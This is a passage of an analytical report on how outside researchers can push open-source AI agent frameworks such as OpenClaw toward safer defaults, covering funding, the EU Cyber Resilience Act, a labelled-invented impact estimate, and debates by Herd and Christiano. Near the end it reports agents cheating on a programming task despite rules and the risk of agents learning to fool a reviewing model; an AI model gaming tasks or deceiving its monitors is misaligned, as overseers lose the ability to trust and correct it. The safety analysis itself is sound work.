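OpenClaw took part in the fund's fourth session. Its maintainers told GitHub that they had learned about security practices and met others with similar problems. One said he now knew what security work to ask his coding agents to do. They did not name any flaw they had fixed or default they had changed because of the programme. Earlier participants reported more concrete results. By GitHub's own count, the first 71 projects made more than 1,100 fixes for problems found by its code scanner, though some of those projects would presumably have done so anyway.

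Other funders pay for different kinds of work. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme, has paid for a full-time security developer at the Python Software Foundation, who can keep improving the same software for years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for maintenance of widely used open-source components. The Dutch foundation NLnet has made grants of €5,000 to €50,000 that individuals can apply for, which may suit an outside researcher better. Some support comes in kind. Patch the Planet supplies engineers, and the company Blacksmith supplies computing capacity that OpenClaw uses to test how its agents run on every pull request.

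A funder can pay someone to write a deletion prompt and maintain it for two years, but usually can't make a project merge it or turn it on by default. A researcher should therefore get the maintainers' agreement before applying.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, can force a company to act. It covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks, if someone supplies them on the EU market, even for free, as part of a commercial activity. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

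As of December 2026, manufacturers have to meet only the reporting duties in Article 14, which have applied since 11 September. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents and inform affected users. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

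A researcher's private report of a flaw doesn't by itself start the 24-hour deadline, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without permission. An agent's misreading of "tidy my inbox" therefore doesn't count as an exploited vulnerability. It is less clear whether a mass deletion caused by a broken control could count as a severe incident.

The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, release products without known exploitable flaws, provide security updates and publish a contact for vulnerability reports. Products must also have a "secure by default configuration". The Act doesn't settle whether an agent that runs shell commands without asking would meet that requirement. For most products, the manufacturer first judges compliance itself, but national authorities can investigate. The most serious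 violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 13 could also help projects that the Act doesn't regulate directly. Manufacturers will have to check the open-source components they use and report any vulnerability they find to the component's maintainers. If they write a fix, they will have to share the relevant code or documentation. A company that sells a product containing OpenClaw, for example, would have to report a flaw it found to OpenClaw's maintainers even if it had repaired its own copy.

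The Act has lighter rules, with no fines, for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. Stewards will have to keep a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that they take part in development, report exploited flaws. On a plain reading, these duties start in December 2027, because they come from Article 24, which did not take effect early.

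Whether a framework falls outside the Act depends mainly on how its owner makes money from it:

- A hobbyist or university group that publishes an agent without making money from it is normally outside. Payment for developing the software, such as a research grant, doesn't by itself make the project commercial.
- People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act for doing so. A researcher can send OpenClaw a fix without becoming its manufacturer.
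- A non-profit's development work doesn't count as commercial if all its earnings after costs go to non-profit aims. The OpenClaw Foundation may fit this description, but it could still be a steward because companies use the software commercially.
- OpenAI is probably a manufacturer for Codex CLI, since it offers the program partly to sell access to its models. LangChain's free library is a harder case because the company sells separate services around it.
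- An agent that runs only as a website is generally outside, unless its online service is a necessary part of a product the Act covers.

These are interpretations of the Act and its recitals (the explanatory notes at its start), not rulings on the named projects. Article 26 requires the European Commission to publish guidance on how the Act applies to open-source software.

### The routes compared

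The table gives rough estimates for someone who wants an agent to ask before it deletes anything.

| Route | Speed | Reach | What it can enforce | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with instructions | Days | People who install it | Nothing, since the model may ignore it | An account on the registry |
| Plugin with code | Weeks | People who install it | A pause before every deletion route it covers | Knowledge of the framework's plugin system |
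| Policy for an outside sandbox | Days to weeks | People who use the sandbox | Fixed bans on tools or addresses, but not a decision about each message | Control of the user's setup, or a user willing to install the policy |
| MCP change | Months to over a year | Potentially many frameworks | A requirement for compliant software, which developers still have to implement | A sponsor and the core maintainers' approval |
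| OWASP or NIST guidance | Months to years | Potentially the whole field | Nothing directly, though buyers may demand compliance | Time to join a project or answer a request for comment |
| Funding | Months | Users of the funded project | Delivery of the paid work, but usually not its adoption | A successful application and a willing maintainer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting now, main duties from December 2027 | Commercial products on the EU market | Legal duties backed by fines, but no explicit rule about deletion prompts | Evidence that a manufacturer or authority will act on |

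## Estimating what outside work changes

Adding a prompt to confirm deletions to OpenClaw saves users' email only if they install the version that contains it and leave it on, and if it catches deletions they would regret. The researcher can take credit only for preventing losses that would have happened without their work, because the maintainers might have made the same change a few months later. If any of these conditions fails completely, the benefit is zero.

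### An invented estimate

Suppose a framework has 100,000 active installations and its maintainers make a deletion prompt the default. All the figures in this example are invented. Soon afterwards, 40% of the installations have the new version and 70% of those keep the default, so the prompt is on in 28,000 of them. Without it, each would have 0.5 incidents a year in which the agent deletes something the user needed, or 14,000 in total. If the prompt prevents 20% of these, the calculation is

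100,000 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 2,800 fewer incidents a year

If the maintainers would have made the same change after six months anyway, the researcher's work prevents 1,400 incidents in the first year and none after that.

The estimate assumes that the change has been merged, so a researcher who is still deciding whether to begin should multiply it by the chance of that happening. If the chance is one in four, the expected benefit of the six-month head start is 350 fewer incidents.

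Halving any input halves the result, but some inputs are much harder to guess than others. The table varies one input at a time, over ranges a researcher might start with. All rows except the last assume that the maintainers would never have made the change themselves.

| Input | First guess | Possible range | Incidents prevented in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active installations | 100,000 | 50,000 to 300,000 | 1,400 to 8,400 |
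| Share updated | 40% | 20% to 80% | 1,400 to 5,600 |
| Share keeping the default | 70% | 40% to 90% | 1,600 to 3,600 |
| Incidents per installation per year | 0.5 | 0.05 to 1 | 280 to 5,600 |
| Reduction in incidents | 20% | 0% to 40% | 0 to 5,600 |
| Time until the maintainers would have acted | 6 months | 1 month to never | About 230 to 2,800 |

The reduction matters most in deciding whether to go ahead, because it could plausibly be zero. If people approve the prompt without reading it, the other inputs make no difference. The incident rate has the next widest range and is much harder to measure.

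The calculation also leaves out side effects. In the example, 12,000 users turn the prompt off. Suppose they can only do that by turning off every approval, and that this raises their rate from 0.5 to 0.7 incidents per user per year. That would add 2,400 incidents a year and reduce the net benefit from 2,800 to 400. Giving the deletion prompt its own switch would avoid most of these extra incidents.

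The prompt also takes users' time. If each decision takes eight seconds, as in Yan's experiment, one extra prompt a day on 28,000 installations would take about 22,700 hours a year, or eight hours for each incident prevented. That may be acceptable if the typical incident is a lost contract, but not if it is a lost temporary file. One prompt a month would take about 16 minutes per incident prevented.

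### Measuring the inputs

Services that distribute software often count downloads by version, which gives a rough idea of how quickly users update. A researcher could estimate how many people keep a default setting by asking volunteers to run the framework's audit command and send in the result, though volunteers are probably more careful than other users. Settings files in public repositories are another source, but they come mostly from programmers.

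A group of volunteers who report every loss could provide the incident rate, which public accident reports can't. If the true rate is 0.5 incidents per person a year, 500 volunteers would report about 21 incidents in a month. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.3 to 0.8 incidents per person a year, which is much narrower than the range in the table.

Measuring the reduction in the same way would take far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, a researcher would need about 350 incidents in the group without the prompt. At 0.5 incidents per person per year, each group would need roughly 8,500 volunteers for a month. A more practical approach is to measure the reduction on test mailboxes, check with a smaller group whether real people refuse the harmful deletions, and accept that the combined figure is approximate.

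Nobody can observe what the maintainers would have done without the researcher's work, but the project's records can help estimate it. If the issue tracker already has a request for the same prompt and a maintainer has assigned it to someone, the researcher's version may bring the change forward by only a few weeks. If users have asked for two years without a reply, the change probably needed outside help. For cases in between, the time similar requests took in the past gives a rough estimate.

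### How open-source software spreads choices

The estimate counts only the framework's own users, but other developers may copy its defaults or build products on it. Max Langenkamp and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this kind of influence in open-source machine learning software, such as the neural network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. They interviewed 23 people and identified three ways in which the software shapes AI. It leads developers to use the same tools and methods, makes new kinds of experiment possible, and creates communities in which users become contributors and sometimes employees.

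Much of the field had standardised on PyTorch by June 2022, when it accounted for 62% of the publicly available code for research papers, compared with 7% for TensorFlow and 1% for the JAX library. Interviewees said they had moved to PyTorch because it was easier to learn, and TensorFlow later adopted a similar interface. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell conclude that users tend to choose the most usable tool, even over a more efficient one. They also found that large companies fund such software partly to gain indirect control over the field, for example by setting defaults and choosing which hardware a library supports.

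Some of this carries over to agent frameworks. MCP and the common skill format have spread across most of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined. Microsoft and Nvidia build products on OpenClaw, so a safer default in OpenClaw could protect people who have never heard of it, if those companies keep the default. OpenClaw's security adviser also began as an outside critic, which fits the finding about communities.

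But a default in an agent library spreads less widely than one in PyTorch, because finished agents generally don't run on such libraries. Pressure to make a library easier to use may also work against safety. A clearer interface makes PyTorch better for everyone, but an approval prompt slows the user down now to prevent a loss that may never happen.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also suggest that the first tasks developers standardise are modular, detailed and much the same everywhere. The mathematics of training a neural network fits this description, but preparing data doesn't, because every dataset is different. By that reasoning, frameworks might come to share the code that pauses a tool call and waits for an answer, while the rules about which deletions matter would still differ between applications. An outsider who wants a design to spread should probably work on the code that pauses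 the call.

The study is weaker evidence about harm. It reports what practitioners said about model-building tools before agents were in wide use, and it didn't measure whether a default made anyone safer.

### Readable plans and early habits

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher who spent about 23 years modelling how the brain produces complex thought, has made one of the fullest arguments for working on agent frameworks. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), he was alarmed by AutoGPT and BabyAGI because he expected them to make language models much more capable and to let anyone run an agent with a harmful goal. They also gave him hope, because they took their goals and reasoned about them in English, so people could read what an agent was trying to do.

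He developed the optimistic case in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). The safety measures he had in mind would require little extra work from developers, because keeping an agent to an ethical goal takes much the same work as keeping it to a practical one. Since developers were likely to build such agents anyway, nobody would have to persuade them to adopt a different kind of AI. He also named weaknesses in the approach: a capable agent would produce far more text than people could read, its written reasoning might not match what the model was computing, and open-source release would make powerful agents available to many people.

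*Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023) contains Herd's most concrete proposal. Before an agent acts on a plan, the framework asks a copy of the model that hasn't seen the earlier conversation how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Further copies estimate how likely each problem is, and if the risk is too high, the framework has the agent revise the plan or ask a person. Herd expected developers to accept this because a check for bad plans also makes an agent more useful. But he warned that developers would be tempted to weaken a reviewer that used too many resources or rejected too many plans, and that an agent could pass the review and still misread its user's goal. In *System 2 Alignment*, he returned to the wider argument that methods built to control costs and improve results can also serve safety with little extra work.

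Supporters of "safety-first cognitive architectures", a loose family of designs from 2022 and 2023, would divide an agent further. Separate models or people would propose plans, choose between them, carry them out and judge the results. Memory would sit outside the models, where people could read and correct it, and each model would have limits on what it could know and do. Because the parts communicate in a form that people can read, someone could stop or edit a plan at several points. Supporters also believe that these systems could perform as well as less safe ones, which would remove a common reason for leaving out safeguards.

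In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini draw the stronger practical conclusion that AI systems built as language agents should get priority for further support. Herd has been more hesitant. According to his profile on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, he increasingly suspects that people should actively build human-like language model agents. He hasn't started doing so himself because he hasn't found enough careful criticism to know whether the idea is wishful thinking.

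Events since 2023 support one part of this case, Herd's prediction that developers would adopt safeguards that require few resources. Claude Code and Codex now use a second model to review risky actions, and in *My research agenda and work* (2026) Herd calls these reviews a minimal version of his internal review. This doesn't show that his posts caused the change, since companies had their own reasons to reduce approval requests and might have made it anyway.

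Most of the popular frameworks haven't fully divided the labour, and one model still plans the work, chooses the actions and marks the job as finished. Separation can also make software less reliable, as the OpenHands team found with its separate sandbox. Readable text helps only if someone reads it, and many of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed didn't always read it.

Another reason to act soon is that habits formed now may last until agents are more capable. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell offer some support for this, arguing that deep learning benefited from convenient tools as well as its technical merits. Once many people used the tools, help and jobs were easier to find, which attracted more people. But AutoGPT initially asked for permission before every command, and that practice didn't last. Early safeguards probably need someone to keep maintaining them.

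### Four reasons the benefit may be small

The model may matter more than the framework. In the 2026 experiment by Shan and colleagues, changing the model made far more difference than adding an approval layer. If next year's model halves harmful deletions, the prompt in the example would prevent 1,400 incidents a year instead of 2,800, even if it worked as well as before. But other 2026 tests found large differences between frameworks running the same model, especially when the model was strong, and a better model can't fix a framework that ignores the user's settings. The evidence supports working on both and favours safeguards that still work when the model behaves unexpectedly.

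AI laboratories may take over what frameworks do. Herd gives an example in a later comment on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, written around the start of 2025. Developers had spent much of their time working around agents' failures to read web pages, but that work lost much of its value when the laboratories gave their models vision. Laboratories are taking over safety functions too. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex come from the companies that make the models, and Codex no longer accepts outside code.

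However, a laboratory that absorbs a function still has to write software to carry out the model's actions, and outsiders can test that software. A failing test or a measured rate of lost rules can outlast the framework in which a researcher found it. An approval screen written for one open-source project is less likely to survive. Outsiders worried about this should put more of their effort into tests and evidence than into features.

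Users may respond to a stricter default by turning it off or moving to a fork without it. Anthropic's data on experienced users and the complaints to OpenClaw's maintainers both suggest that this is a serious risk. The estimate already allows for 30% of users turning the prompt off, but real losses could be higher. Forks seem a smaller problem because most people use the official version, though there appear to be no published figures on how many people have changed frameworks over a safety default. The best response is to choose defaults that rarely interrupt people, such as Hermes's block on a few disastrous commands.

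Better frameworks may also make AI more capable, and so bring dangers before society is ready for them. Unlike the other objections, this one implies that successful work could do harm. How serious it is depends on how much of an agent's ability comes from the framework. Mini-SWE-Agent's scores suggest that most of it comes from the model, but the experiments cited in *Mingbird* suggest that the framework can matter a great deal.

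### Christiano's argument and its critics

The best-known discussion of this risk is *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. He mainly argued that publishing what AI systems can and can't do reduces risk, even if it attracts more investment. He also argued, more tentatively, that improving agents was neutral or perhaps good for safety.

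He gave two reasons for the claim about agents. The first is that an agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model if it breaks a job into steps people understand. He thought a weaker model was less likely to deceive its makers, and that readable steps gave people more places to intervene.

The other reason was what he called an "overhang". In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. If people left the easy improvements to agents undiscovered, someone could make them all at once later, when models were more powerful. Making them early would speed up AI now but slow it down later.

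Christiano guessed that each day of progress gained now by improving agents would give back half a day later, and he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of preparation later, with powerful AI systems available to study, was worth about twice as much as a day now. With those figures, the loss and the gain cancel out:

−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

If 0.9 days were given back, the gain would be worth 0.8 of a present day. If nothing were given back, the whole day would be lost, which is why he called the effect ambiguous. He strongly discouraged speeding up agents as a way to improve safety, partly because other researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

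Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the main objection in the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He expected companies to get better agents by training models on long, complicated tasks and rewarding good results, known as end-to-end reinforcement learning. The model would then do more of its planning internally, where people would find it hard to check. Christiano replied that useful systems already worked by imitating human steps, and guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference.

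Another commenter pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its developers had removed parts of its framework one at a time and found that those parts mattered. The commenter agreed that a specially trained model might do better, but thought people would often build a workable framework first because training is expensive.

Other comments challenged the overhang argument. One person replied that work on agents now would also teach people how to build them, so they could put each new model to use faster. Another thought Christiano was assuming that the next big advance wouldn't itself be catastrophic. A third thought the most important question was what people would have done anyway. Testing a dangerous kind of agent safely is useful if someone is about to build it, but inventing one that nobody would have tried is much harder to justify.

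### Which premises still hold

Agents still work largely through text and tool calls that people can read, as Christiano expected, but his guess about training has held up much less well. Habryka was closer to being right about the importance of training. In a comment from around the start of 2025, Herd explained that models needed specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to become good at reasoning step by step. In his 2026 review, Herd judged his own forecasts about frameworks "largely wrong about speed and ordering", because systems like AutoGPT did not quickly become useful.

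It is less clear whether the written reasoning will stay trustworthy. In a later exchange in the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, one commenter argued that today's kind of model reasons poorly through several steps without writing them down. Another replied that models solve many problems with no visible reasoning, and that DeepSeek's model already wrote some strange things. A framework can record every tool call in either case, so a log of actions is a safer basis for oversight than the model's explanation of them.

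Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, where a system earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted. That now looks doubtful, because some agents in the 2026 tests by Salle and colleagues cheated on a programming task despite explicit rules against it. One of the 2023 commenters said reward hacking could affect safeguards too, since an agent trained to get its actions past a reviewing model may learn to fool the reviewer.

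The overhang premise has weakened because companies now invest heavily in agents. By Christiano's reasoning, once investment in an area is high, slower progress later offsets less of any acceleration now. Each day of acceleration would therefore do more harm than his estimate implied. But one outsider is also less likely to speed up progress much when large paid teams are looking for the same improvements.

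His argument for sharing information has held up best. He estimated that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the harm from the extra acceleration, but he called this a wild guess, and nobody has measured either one. The argument doesn't depend on agents being a safe kind of AI, though, and at least one commenter accepted it while doubting that they are. It supports publishing failure rates and tests of safeguards as an outside researcher, although a detailed account of a weakness can also help developers build a more capable agent.

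Some safety work risks speeding up AI capabilities more than other safety work does. A deletion prompt slightly slows an agent and may reduce how many jobs it finishes, so it adds almost nothing to capability. Better compaction could preserve a user's rules but also let an agent work unsupervised for much longer. A researcher can check for this effect by recording finished jobs as well as unsafe actions. If the change greatly increases the number of finished jobs, the researcher could contribute only the part that protects the user's rules, such as the separate constraint list, and leave the rest to the project's developers.
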